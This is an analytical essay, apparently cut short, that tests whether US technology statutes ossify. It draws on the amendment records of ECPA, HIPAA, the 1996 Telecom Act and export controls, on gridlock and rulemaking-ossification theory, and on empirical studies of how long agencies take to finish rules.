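# Do technology statutes ossify? The amendment record of US privacy, telecom and export control law

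## The belief, the four regimes and how to test it

US federal technology law consists of statutes, which Congress passes, and regulations, which agencies issue under powers that statutes give them. Many of the statutes that still govern phones, email and health records date from the 1980s and 1990s. Lawyers, campaigners and legislators commonly say that such laws stay as they were on the day Congress passed them. The "pacing problem" is the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow. A rule "ossifies" when it stays in force, unchanged because changing it is too hard, after the technology its drafters had in mind has changed.

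Four US regimes have amendment records long enough to test the belief that technology statutes ossify: health privacy, government access to communications, telecommunications and export controls. The result matters to legislators now writing statutes on artificial intelligence, who must decide how much to specify in the text and how much to leave open.

### Who holds the belief

*The Technology Canon* (Finnegan, 2024), a law review note on how courts should read old statutes, opens with the belief: "Technology evolves quickly but statutes do not." One of Finnegan's examples is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which sets the terms on which police and prosecutors can obtain private messages. Finnegan writes that many of its core provisions remain unchanged, although 97% of Americans now own a cell phone and only about 25,000 had one in the mid-1980s. Statutes go unchanged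 partly because gridlock has pushed Congress toward huge combined bills, after which it may not return to a subject for a decade.

One of Finnegan's footnotes gives a counterexample. In 1974 the Supreme Court declined to bring cable television under a copyright statute more than half a century old and left the problem to Congress, which solved it within two years. Finnegan suspects that copyright is special because its owners can afford to lobby, but leaves the question open.

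A blunter version of the belief, applied only to ECPA, is that the statute has not been amended since 1986. Taken literally, this is false, as the list of amending laws printed under the statute's main section on stored messages shows. The law firm ZwillGen made the claim in *ECPA is Older than Top Gun* (2017), writing that the statute "has not been amended since 1986", and the sentence remained after the firm updated the page in April 2026. CIO Dive, a trade news site, likewise reported that the statute "has not been updated", and the ACLU's *Modernizing the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA)* describes electronic privacy law as standing still while technology raced ahead. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) uses the more careful wording "untouched in many material ways", which is the version worth testing.

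The third group of believers is in telecommunications. On March 26, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing to mark thirty years of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Its chairman, Richard Hudson, said that "the world of 1996 looks nothing like the world of today" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *C&T Subcommittee Holds Hearing to Review the 1996 Telecom Act*, 2026). The majority staff noted in its briefing memo that Congress had sought no further major reform since the Act (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The senior Democrat, Matsui, was more positive, saying the Act had "in many ways" succeeded (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2026). Jamison (2026), in *Congress Takes Up an Old Problem*, found that both parties agreed the statute no longer fits how Americans communicate, and warned that any replacement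 would have the same problem.

The people who hold this belief want opposite things. Privacy groups want Congress to write stronger protections, while Thierer (2026), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “The Telecommunications Act of 1996”*, wants it to wind down most of the old telecommunications rules within two or three years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because everyone who wants a rewrite has a reason to call the existing text obsolete. They also offer little measurement. A 2020 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front calls Congress a "non-actor" on technology policy, then concedes that the trend is hard to track statistically because the meaning of "technology policy" keeps shifting.

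### How federal law changes

A statute becomes law when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Only another statute can change its words. After each section, the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, prints a source credit that lists every public law that enacted or amended that section. This makes a claim like ZwillGen's easy to check.

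A regulation, or rule, is a binding text that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it. Giving an agency that power is called delegation. Agencies have technical expertise and can settle details that Congress left open, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. They usually make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. It then takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, reviews them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

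Those sixty days are a minimum. Before publication, agencies must send significant rules to a White House office that reviews their content and, for the most costly ones, their cost-benefit analysis. After publication, a court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Congress can also cancel a rule through a fast-track resolution. An agency may skip notice and comment when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, or when the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function.

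Courts can interpret either kind of text, or hold that the Constitution forbids applying it in some way, but they cannot change the words. The standard example is in ECPA, which requires a warrant for the contents of an email stored on a provider's server for 180 days or less, but allows the government to get older mail with a subpoena or a lesser court order, neither of which requires probable cause. In 1986 people downloaded their mail, so a message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant whatever the message's age. ZwillGen reports that internet providers commonly rely on the ruling to insist on warrants.

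Litigation is slow too. Brookings measured the time from the disputed search to the Supreme Court's decision in four leading cases on new technology. It was more than nine years for thermal imaging of a house, more than six for a GPS tracker on a car, almost five for the search of an arrested person's phone, and more than seven for cell-tower location records.

Courts also limit how far agencies can stretch old statutes. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency that wants to apply an old statute to a new service now has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

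### The four regimes

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis of federal health privacy law. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that process their claims. Most of the privacy and security requirements are in regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services wrote under delegated power and can revise by notice and comment.

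ECPA governs when the government may obtain communications and when providers such as Google or Verizon may disclose them. Its three parts cover live interception, stored messages and account records, and devices that log dialing and addressing information. No agency can rewrite these access rules, so revision falls to Congress, while the courts enforce the Fourth Amendment.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was the first major overhaul of the Communications Act of 1934, which regulates telephone, broadcast, wireless and cable services in separate titles. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes rules under the 1934 act. It also has an unusual power, called forbearance, to stop applying parts of the telecommunications statute that it finds are no longer needed.

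Export controls determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may receive them, and what license is required. The main statute for commercial items with military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the regulations and the list of controlled items, and can usually revise both without notice and comment. For long periods before 2018, the governing statute had expired but the regulations stayed in force.

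So the regimes differ in how hard their text is to change, the feature most central to the belief. Every change to ECPA's wording needs an act of Congress, while an agency can change an export control by publishing a notice.

### Why "ossified" needs defining

Scholars first applied the word "ossification" to regulations. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, recalls in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* that a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency used it to describe a rulemaking process that presidents, courts and Congress had loaded with analytical requirements. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, observed that administrative law scholars had widely accepted the idea without serious empirical testing. Labor lawyers then applied the word to a statute. Reddy (2024), in *Labor Law Breaks Free*, recounts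 Cynthia Estlund's 2002 argument that political gridlock, hostile court decisions and the design of the labor statute itself had closed American labor law to reform. A claim of ossification means little unless it specifies whether the statute or the regulation is stuck, because a slow agency and a deadlocked Congress are different problems with different remedies.

Even then, text and effect can come apart, in both directions.

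Congress has repeatedly amended ECPA's section on stored messages but kept its outdated 180-day limit. The source credit in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists amending laws from 1988 to 2018. One of them, from 2016, inserted a clause about courts-martial into the sentence that contains the limit but left the limit unchanged. A simple amendment count, meaning the number of later laws that changed a provision regardless of the size or direction of the change, would make this section look actively updated.

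In telecommunications, by contrast, the FCC has moved broadband between two legal categories several times since 2002 while the statutory definitions stayed the same. *Experts Call for Modernization, Rewrite of 1996 Telecom Act* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Michael O'Rielly, a former FCC commissioner, told the 2026 hearing that much of the current law "has been diluted over time". The source credits alone would not show these changes.

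Political scientists have names for these movements. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines drift as a change in a policy's effects that comes from changed circumstances while the formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. The simplest case is a minimum wage that Congress does not raise as prices rise. Conversion means reinterpreting existing rules for new purposes, and layering means adding a new policy on top of an old one. Galvin and Hacker regard patches and workarounds as second-best because they leave the old policy in place and create new complications around it. The 180-day rule supports their view. Senator Ron Wyden, reintroducing a bill to repeal the rule in June 2026, said that a single appeals court decision was "the only thing standing" between the government and warrantless access to old email (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson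 Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails*, 2026).

The hardest part of the definition is its last clause, "because changing the rule is too hard." A rule can also sit unchanged because nobody with power wants to change it. Reddy argues that this was true of labor law: the National Labor Relations Board had ample authority under the supposedly ossified statute once it had the political will to use it. Thierer's testimony gives examples of regulations repealed late. The FCC dropped its Morse code test, which applicants for some radio licenses still had to pass, only in 2007. It deleted its rules on telegraphs and phone booths only in 2025, though it could have proposed repeal long before. Those rules had little left to govern, so their long survival is weak evidence that repeal was hard. Failed attempts at change are better evidence of difficulty. For example, lack of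 support does not explain why a bill to end the 180-day rule stalled in the Senate after the House passed it by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016.

### The test

The test takes a provision that technology has overtaken, meaning one that still binds people but rests on an assumption about technology that is no longer true. It records which of four possible outcomes followed, how long that took, and whether any change fixed the outdated part.

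| Outcome | What counts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by statute | Congress amends or replaces the provision | Copyright and cable television, 1976 |
| Changed by regulation | An agency revises its own rule | The FCC's Morse code test for radio licenses, 2007 |
| Worked around | Courts, agencies or companies change the practical effect while the text stays | ECPA's 180-day rule since 2010 |
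| Left frozen | Nobody changes the text or how it applies | ECPA's 180-day rule before 2010 |

A provision that drifts counts as frozen, because its effects change only because circumstances do. The same provision can pass through several outcomes, as the 180-day rule did, so each outcome needs a date.

The starting date takes some judgment, because technology seldom overtakes a law on a particular day. The first court ruling, official report or bill to identify the problem is a usable marker, but it tends to come late, which makes the delay look shorter than it was. The record has separate entries for whether anything changed and whether the outdated part was fixed. The 2016 court-martial clause changed the statute but did not fix the outdated part, and *Warshak* fixed the practice of most providers without removing the government's statutory power.

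It also helps to split each provision into who it covers, what they must do, and any numbers it sets. ECPA's section on stored messages has all three. It covers providers of two kinds of service, as Congress defined them in 1986, requires them to hand over messages when the government presents the right legal papers, and sets a threshold of 180 days. These parts can become outdated at different times. The duty to disclose on a warrant works as well for cloud storage as it did for dial-up mail, but the 180-day threshold became outdated once people began keeping years of mail online. Numbers are also the easiest part to design for change. Galvin and Hacker note that policymakers try hard to include provisions that update themselves, such as indexing to inflation. An adjustable threshold, which is a number that decides who or what falls under a rule and can change without a new statute, serves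 the same purpose.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Nobody has assigned expiry dates to technology statutes at random, and the four regimes differ in their lobbies, courts and stakes as well as in how much Congress delegated. Single cases can easily mislead. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) points out that a rule that seems to have stalled in White House review may have stalled because of policy uncertainty or a dispute within the agency. Inaction is even harder to study because it leaves few traces, and *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) observes that drift is a demanding concept to study empirically.

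Several kinds of evidence must substitute for the experiment. Statistics on lawmaking and rulemaking show what is typical but don't distinguish a renumbered paragraph from a reform. Source credits and the notes beneath them show which words changed and when, but not what happened in practice. Rulemaking records add the dates of proposals and final rules, and court rulings show where a law's effects changed while its text stayed the same. A threshold's successive values can be compared with the growth of the technology it measures. A lapse, the period after a law expires without renewal, is the closest thing to an experiment because it shows what people do once the statute is gone.

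Most of this evidence is biased toward provisions that nobody repaired, because those become famous as examples of outdated law. The copyright rule that Congress fixed in two years gets only a brief mention, and rules that agencies updated on time seldom get even that. A sample drawn from complaints will therefore overstate how often law fails to keep up with technology, so routine amendments deserve as much attention as the 180-day rule.

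## Theory: why technology law might fall behind, and why it might not

Amendment records are hard to interpret without a theory of when law should change. Some scholars expect Congress and the agencies to fall further behind technology every decade. Others expect courts and agencies to adapt old text to new devices, or think most old text needs no adapting. These views predict different amendment records, so the evidence can count against any of them.

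### What makes a law obsolete

*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador 2026) reviewed 62 legal works published between 1930 and 2024 and found that few writers who call a law obsolete define the word. Salvador calls a rule obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined the assumptions behind it, so that it has become less likely to produce mostly desirable effects.

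A law can fall behind technology in four ways. People may stop obeying it, as many did with copyright once the internet made copying cheap. They may obey it without achieving its goal. For example, US wiretap law protected messages in transit, so a federal court held that the Secret Service had not intercepted emails when it seized the computer that stored them. The reason for the law may disappear. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her children unless he was impotent, which made sense until tests could establish paternity. Or the law may start to do harm, as the old doctrine that landowners control the air "up to the heavens" would have done once airplanes crossed their land.

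Calling a rule obsolete therefore requires a view about what the rule is for. A prosecutor and a privacy lawyer could agree on every fact about ECPA's 180-day limit and still disagree about whether it has failed. Obsolescence is also different from ossification. Salvador treats it as ordinary for rules to wear out, and sees the problem as institutions that fail to notice and respond.

Of the 12 pre-2000 works in Salvador's sample, 10 do not treat technology as a main cause of legal obsolescence, and the older literature was mostly about how to remove statutes that had lasted too long. Of the 50 later works, 42 discuss technology, and the usual question is how to keep new rules from becoming outdated too soon.

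### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor who co-edited a 2011 book on the pacing problem, wrote that rapid progress "would likely make any regulatory enactments obsolete before their ink dried" (quoted by Salvador). Thierer laid out the causes in The Bridge (2018). Inventors combine microchips, sensors, software and networks, all of which keep getting cheaper. The price of data transit, for example, fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017. People adopt new products so fast that regulators find it hard to take them away. Government also loses its ability to adapt, because legislators add new programs and seldom remove old ones.

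The argument is that technology changes at an accelerating rate while lawmakers revise rules slowly and do not speed up, so the gap between law and the world keeps widening.

Rapid technical change makes the law fall behind only if it usually undermines something a rule depends on, and often it does not. Data transit became 60,000 times cheaper without making a law against fraud any less useful. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives the example of the electric can opener, which saves time and calls for no change in the law. A rule's risk of becoming outdated depends on how often technology makes possible conduct that its drafters never considered. By that measure, a limit stated in units of computing speed is about as likely to become outdated as a rule can be, while a ban on theft is hardly at risk.

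Thierer's own example, the Microsoft antitrust case, shows how slow litigation can be, since rival browsers eroded Internet Explorer's position without help from the courts. But the antitrust statute still applied, even though it was over a century old.

Two findings would count against the pacing argument. The first is that many provisions still work after big changes in the technology they govern. The second is that Congress and the agencies take about as long to repair outdated provisions now as they did in the 1970s, relative to how fast the technology moves. If the gap is widening, that delay should have grown.

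### Why Congress leaves statutes alone

A bill can fail in committee, on the floor of either chamber, through a filibuster or by presidential veto. Freeman and Spence's *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014) uses a model associated with the political scientist Keith Krehbiel to show how these obstacles protect a policy that most legislators dislike.

In a legislature of eleven members, ordered from left to right by the policy each prefers, the sixth member's preferred policy wins if a simple majority decides, because at least six members would vote to move any other policy toward it. But suppose ending a filibuster takes seven votes and current policy lies between the fifth and sixth members. Six members want to move it to the right and five do not, so the majority is one vote short and the policy stays. The same happens to any policy between the fifth and seventh members, a range political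 scientists call the gridlock interval.

If the legislators' views spread out, the fifth and seventh end up further apart and the interval widens. A president well to the right, whose veto takes eight votes to override, extends the interval to the eighth legislator. Party leaders can widen it further by keeping bills off the floor when most of their own members oppose them.

If a new statute needs more than a bare majority and legislators disagree widely, old statutes survive after most legislators want them changed. Freeman and Spence find that disagreement has grown. Moderates fell from more than 30% of each chamber in 1970 to less than 10% by 2014. Congress substantially amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 but passed no major environmental statute in the next quarter century.

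Technology can change what a policy does, or what legislators want, while the statute's text stays the same. A modest shift leaves the policy inside the interval, but a large one can push it out, and then a supermajority exists to change it. The model therefore predicts that Congress will fix large misfits and leave moderate ones alone.

But polarization cannot be the whole explanation. Freeman and Spence themselves cite a history of the Communications Act in which Congress rejected the FCC's pleas to modernize the statute over a fifty-year period that ended well before polarization reached its present level. In their model, gridlock occurs only where a sizable minority objects, yet the bill to end the 180-day rule stalled after a unanimous House vote. A few well-placed opponents or a shortage of floor time may explain such cases. Langevoort's *Statutory Obsolescence and the Judicial Process*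 (1987) blamed political inertia and special interest pressure for the survival of banking statutes whose assumptions about the market no longer held.

A run of repairs to moderately outdated provisions in Congress's most polarized years would be the best evidence against the gridlock theory.

### Why agencies leave regulations alone

Delegation should avoid these problems, but McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that agencies had stopped making full use of it. The general rulemaking statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Under later requirements, an agency must also answer every significant comment and, for many rules, analyze the effects on small businesses or on state and local budgets. A company that opposes a rule can pay consultants to attack every detail, and the agency has to answer every criticism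 because a court may send back the entire rule over one unanswered point.

In his Senate testimony, *Justice Denied*, McGarity (2013) argued that an agency that has been through the process once "has every incentive to leave well enough alone" rather than revise its existing rules. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit to force it.

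McGarity argues that agencies avoid the expense and risk of writing or revising rules, so they revise regulations less often than circumstances warrant and make policy by other means. The highway safety agency, for instance, largely gave up writing rules and relied on ordering recalls. Other agencies issue guidance documents, or "interim" rules that take effect without prior comment and never become final. A regulation can therefore stay the same while the agency's policy changes, with less public input than in ordinary rulemaking.

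McGarity has narrowed his claim since 1992. After Yackee and Yackee, and Jordan in *Ossification Revisited* (2000), reported less ossification than he had described, he conceded that the rulemaking process works well enough for routine rules and limited his thesis to "high stakes" ones. Averages across all rules can therefore no longer refute it. His definition of high stakes is partly circular because it includes rules whose stakes are especially high. But it also includes rules that launch a new regulatory program, which an outsider can identify in advance.

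Export controls usually change without notice and comment, so comparing them with the HIPAA rules gives a rough test of whether procedure slows agencies down. If it does, the export rules should change much more often. If both sets of rules are equally stale, that would count against McGarity. If the export rules do change more often, that would support McGarity less than it seems to, because national security gives officials reasons to act quickly that health privacy does not.

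### How old law can stretch

Bennett Moses objects to the image of law losing a race with technology, because it lumps together four different problems.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a rule of its own | Motor vehicles sharing roads | Traffic laws |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Whether litigants had to hand over computer data as "documents" | An amendment in 1970 that named computer data |
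| A rule now covers too much or too little | An evidence rule that required original business entries, which computers routinely overwrite | Many courts changed the rule to admit printouts |
| The reason for a rule has gone | Exclusive radio frequencies, once the only way to avoid interference | Regulators opened more of the spectrum to shared use |

She argues that these problems suit different institutions, and that a legal system with several of them can keep working even when no one rewrites a given statute. The system would fail where only one institution can fix a problem and that institution is deadlocked. ECPA's access rules come close to this, though *Warshak* changed the practice anyway.

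Freeman and Spence argue that agencies should update old statutes when Congress cannot act, because agencies have more expertise than Congress or the courts and need fewer approvals than Congress, while presidents and judges keep them in check. EPA, for example, applied the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases after Congress had left the law untouched for more than twenty years, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applied a 1935 statute to competitive power markets. Agencies also show restraint, sometimes reading their own authority narrowly to avoid losing in court. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, introduced the article with an older example, an 1899 statute against obstructing navigable waters that was put to new use in the modern environmental era.

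Old wording limits how far a statute can be applied to new problems. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, found that courts were more sympathetic to a novel reading when Congress had proved unable to legislate, but warned that the old statute often fits the new problem badly. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Jonathan Adler raised a democratic objection, which he developed with Chris Walker. He argued that the Congress that granted a power decades ago never considered the problem an agency now uses it to address, so the older the delegation, the weaker the case that it reflects a legislative choice.

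Events since 2014 have also weakened the theory. Bennett Moses, like Freeman and Spence, counted on the judicial deference to agencies that ended when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Freeman and Spence also expected agency policies that survived review to last, because businesses would adjust to them. The FCC's repeated reclassification of broadband is evidence against that, and similar reversals in other fields would be further evidence.

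### Whether new technology needs new law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, questions whether an unamended law is a problem. He argues that tort, contract, property and criminal law already cover most of what people do with new devices, because courts apply them to conduct and harm of any kind: "Fraud is still fraud." He also argues that laws aimed at a particular technology tend to be worse than the general law they displace, because legislators cannot forecast technology and organized companies shape the bills. He concludes that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". His examples include a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and the even smaller Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

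Dickinson and McGarity agree that agencies struggle to revise rules. McGarity wants to make revision easier, while Dickinson sees the difficulty as a reason not to write a rule, since a hasty one may become permanent.

The American railroads are a hard case for Dickinson's thesis, because there the general law became obsolete and a statute written for one technology repaired it. Judges in the 1840s held that railroad workers assumed the risks of their job, so an injured worker could not recover damages from the company. Inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers, but the doctrine left companies little reason to buy them. In 1890 only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Congress required safety equipment in 1893, and barred companies that lacked it from using the assumed-risk defense.

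Case-by-case law can also favor organized interests, a fault Dickinson finds in legislation. Bennett Moses recounts how the Illinois Supreme Court treated rail lines as public thoroughfares, which helped railroads avoid a duty to fence them. A later decision took the opposite view, and the railroad in that case also won.

Dickinson's argument applies unevenly to the four regimes. A general law of fraud might protect customers of a phone company or a hospital reasonably well, but no general law determines which computer chips may be exported without a license. His thesis would be weaker if such gaps were common and Congress often closed them with specific statutes that lasted.

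### Technology-neutral drafting

Technology-neutral drafting, which defines a rule by conduct or harm rather than by a particular device, is meant to produce a specific statute that does not age. Bennett Moses tests this idea with car brakes. A rule that all cars must have anti-lock brakes favors one product. A rule that cars must stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes alike, but would exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule against harmful collisions would allow that car. The most general rule, a duty to "preserve human life", covers every possible invention but gives engineers no guidance.

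She advises drafting for the highest-level goal at which the rule still works, and avoiding shorthand such as "document" when the drafter means any preserved communication. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Legislators in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", but the word became ambiguous once in vitro fertilization allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. Broader wording also does nothing about some kinds of obsolescence. It might have brought stored email under the wiretap law, but, as Salvador points out, it would not have made anyone obey copyright.

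Paul Ohm made the contrary case in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), which Salvador cites. Neutral wording lets a surveillance power spread to each new technology without a new vote in Congress. On this view, the obsolescence that other drafters try to prevent is useful, because when technology makes a narrowly written power out of date, Congress has to decide again how much the government may see.

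Whether narrow wording protects anyone depends on what officials may do in situations the statute does not cover. Where they may do only what the law authorizes, they lack a power until they ask for it. But where they may do whatever the law does not forbid, narrow wording leaves the public unprotected, as it did when the Secret Service read the emails on the seized computer. Surveillance statutes contain both kinds of provision, so a drafter could sensibly write the limits broadly and the powers narrowly.

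Ohm's argument also depends on Congress returning to the subject, which the gridlock model gives reason to doubt. The relevant evidence for his argument is how soon Congress revisited surveillance provisions after technology had overtaken them. The relevant evidence for neutral drafting is whether broadly worded provisions needed fewer amendments or merely moved the same disputes into court.

### When delay helps

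Slow change in the law can also be useful, though the arguments that law lags behind technology all treat it as a harm. Companies invest and design products around existing rules, and each revision wastes some of that work. Dickinson counts durability among the law's main virtues for this reason, and warns that early regulation can lock in early designs.

Waiting also gives lawmakers time to learn what they are regulating. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Copying moved to the internet, and in Bennett Moses's account the law has failed to compensate them for the vast amount of copying there. If Congress had waited a few years, it might have written a more useful statute. Thierer goes further and says innovation advocates are generally right to see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit".

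Others defend delay in rulemaking specifically. An essay published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, argues that for major rules, the benefit of getting them right through more formal procedures could outweigh the delay. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* also defends ossification. Jordan makes a milder case that judicial review makes agencies give better reasons, though it may also discourage them from writing complex rules.

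Delaying a rule can cause large, measurable harm. In 2013 the workplace safety agency proposed a limit on silica dust, which was already a notorious hazard, and estimated that the limit would prevent nearly 700 deaths and 1,600 new cases of lung disease a year. Delay makes more sense where the facts are still changing and a mistaken rule would do more harm than no rule.

Once a rule exists, the two benefits of delay also conflict, because reliance is a reason to keep the rule and learning is a reason to change it. Learning has no value if nobody can act on it. McGarity noticed that slow procedure therefore discourages experiments, since an agency will not try a flexible or temporary rule if it expects that undoing it will be as hard as making it. Freeman and Spence hoped that agencies would try different approaches and discover which ones work, but that requires rules to be easy enough to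 revise in response. Sunset clauses are one way to force a second look, but they remove some of the stability that people rely on.

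## Statistics: how often laws are amended and how long rules take

Agencies change the law far more often than Congress does. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) reports that in 2001 Congress passed 136 public laws, 24 of them major statutes, while agencies issued 3,453 rules, 70 of them "significant". That label applies mainly to rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

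Regulations therefore outnumber statutes about 25 to 1. But the total number of laws passed is a poor measure of how often Congress updates existing statutes, because a law that names a post office counts as much as one that rewrites the Communications Act. The useful measure is the number of amendments listed in the source credits, which a researcher has to count one section at a time.

Regulations are easier to study in bulk. Agencies publish dated proposals and final rules in the Federal Register, and twice a year they list their rules in progress in the Unified Agenda, which has electronic records going back to 1983. Researchers have used these records to measure how long rules take to write and how often agencies revisit them.

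### How long a rule takes

The broadest study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), uses data from 1983 to 2006 on every active rule-writing agency. Cary Coglianese's review in The Regulatory Review puts the number of rules at 14,495, all begun in 1988 or later. Agencies finished most of them well within two years of the proposal, and Yackee and Yackee concluded that their results "largely disconfirm the ossification thesis".

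They also tested whether rules that faced more procedure took longer, after allowing for factors such as department budgets and deadlines set by Congress or a court. Rules that went through White House review finished sooner, as did rules subject to the three other procedural requirements they tested. For White House review, this held for rules finished within about 21 months. Among the few that took longer for other reasons, review was associated with extra delay. They guess that reviewed rules usually finish sooner because agencies pay more attention to rules the White House is watching.

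That is plausible, but it limits what the finding means. The rules that get White House review are often the ones senior officials already care about, and that interest, rather than the review, may move them along. Adding a review to a neglected rule might only slow it down.

Coglianese cites other studies with similar findings. Of ten agencies that O'Connell examined closely, nine averaged less than two years per rule. A 1992 analysis of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. A 2002 comparison of US states found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but procedure did not.

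*Ossification's Demise?* (Johnson 2008) examined EPA, an agency that McGarity's followers would expect to be slow. Academics had said that a rule often takes three to five years, but EPA generally finished the rules it issued between 2001 and 2005 in one and a half to two years. Rules with the heaviest procedural requirements took little longer than the rest. The rules EPA issued were not easy ones, since opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant rules in court.

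Johnson did not conclude that the problem had gone away, because durations would also be short if EPA had stopped writing its most contentious rules.

For example, suppose an agency wants to update ten rules. Eight are routine, and it finishes each in a year. The ninth has determined opponents and is still not final after six years of work. The agency never proposes the tenth because it looks unlikely to succeed. The average for the finished rules is one year. Including the time already spent on the ninth raises the average to more than a year and a half, and it is still rising. The tenth appears in no public record, so no average can include it. If the agency gave up on two other difficult rules, its average for finished rules would still be one year.

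Any study based on completed rules has this bias to some degree. Researchers can reduce it by also counting the proposals agencies abandoned, which takes much more work.

### Before and after the mid-1970s

Yackee and Yackee's 2012 study looked for ossification at the Department of the Interior. Legal scholars had dated ossification to the second half of the 1970s, when court review and White House oversight were growing, so Yackee and Yackee wanted data from before and after. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period and it regulates many different things, including mining, grazing, endangered species and national parks. They found every proposal on which the department sought public comment from 1950 to 1990 and matched each one to its final rule, if it had one. This took more than a year, and they found 2,718 final rules.

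| Interior Department rulemaking | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Share of proposals that became final | almost 89% | almost 88% |
| Share of final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Share of final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

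The department wrote 50 percent more rules than before and abandoned proposals at about the same rate, but it became slower. The authors call the slowdown their strongest evidence of a change in rulemaking, though they doubt that it amounts to ossification.

The disagreement is about how long rulemaking can take before it counts as ossified. The study bases its threshold on McGarity, who described one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s and was troubled by the prospect of five. It counts rulemaking as ossified if most rules take more than two years. Interior's rulemaking is not ossified by that standard, since the department finished about 90% of its later rules within two years and only 17 rules in the whole sample took five years or more.

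They also argue that the extra time benefited the public. A 1959 Park Service rule covered public comments in one stock sentence, which did not reveal whether anyone had commented. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering the comments.

The growth in volume is weaker evidence than it looks because it came largely from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which went from 18 proposals a year to 50 after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it species to list. The Bureau of Mines fell from four proposals a year to one every five years after it lost its safety powers to other agencies. How many rules an agency writes depends heavily on what Congress has told it to do, and the count can rise even as the agency grows more reluctant to revise existing rules.

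The study did test one form of evasion, McGarity's claim that agencies avoid notice and comment by making policy through less formal documents. Interior's output of regulations without public comment showed no upward trend, and neither did the Fish and Wildlife Service's press releases. None of the eleven Interior officials interviewed in 2010 thought informal documents were a good substitute, largely because courts deferred to rules that had gone through notice and comment and might not defer to anything else. That reason is weaker now that *Chevron* has been overruled.

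McGarity objected over dinner that the authors had tested the wrong claim. He meant that rulemaking is worse than it should be, and they had asked whether it was worse than it used to be. If the need for rules had doubled, a 50% rise in output would be a shortfall. The authors replied with an opinion index that tracks how much government Americans want. Americans wanted less government in the later period than in the 1960s, so unmet demand did not seem to be growing.

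The index is a poor measure of need, especially for technology. Voters can want less government overall while a particular rule becomes outdated, and new devices create work for an agency regardless of the public mood. The paper itself called for a better measure of demand.

### Whether they measured the wrong rules

Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor who had long accepted the ossification thesis, replied in the same issue of the law review with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He praised the dataset but denied that it tested anything he believed.

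He objects mainly to which rules they counted. He says that ossification affects high-stakes, controversial rules, of which there are only about a hundred a year, and he admits that he and others had often described it too broadly. His objection is sound because an average across all rules can hide long delays in a few. In O'Connell's figures for 2001, significant rules were 2% of the total. If those rules took ten years each and the other 98% took one, the average would still be about 14 months.

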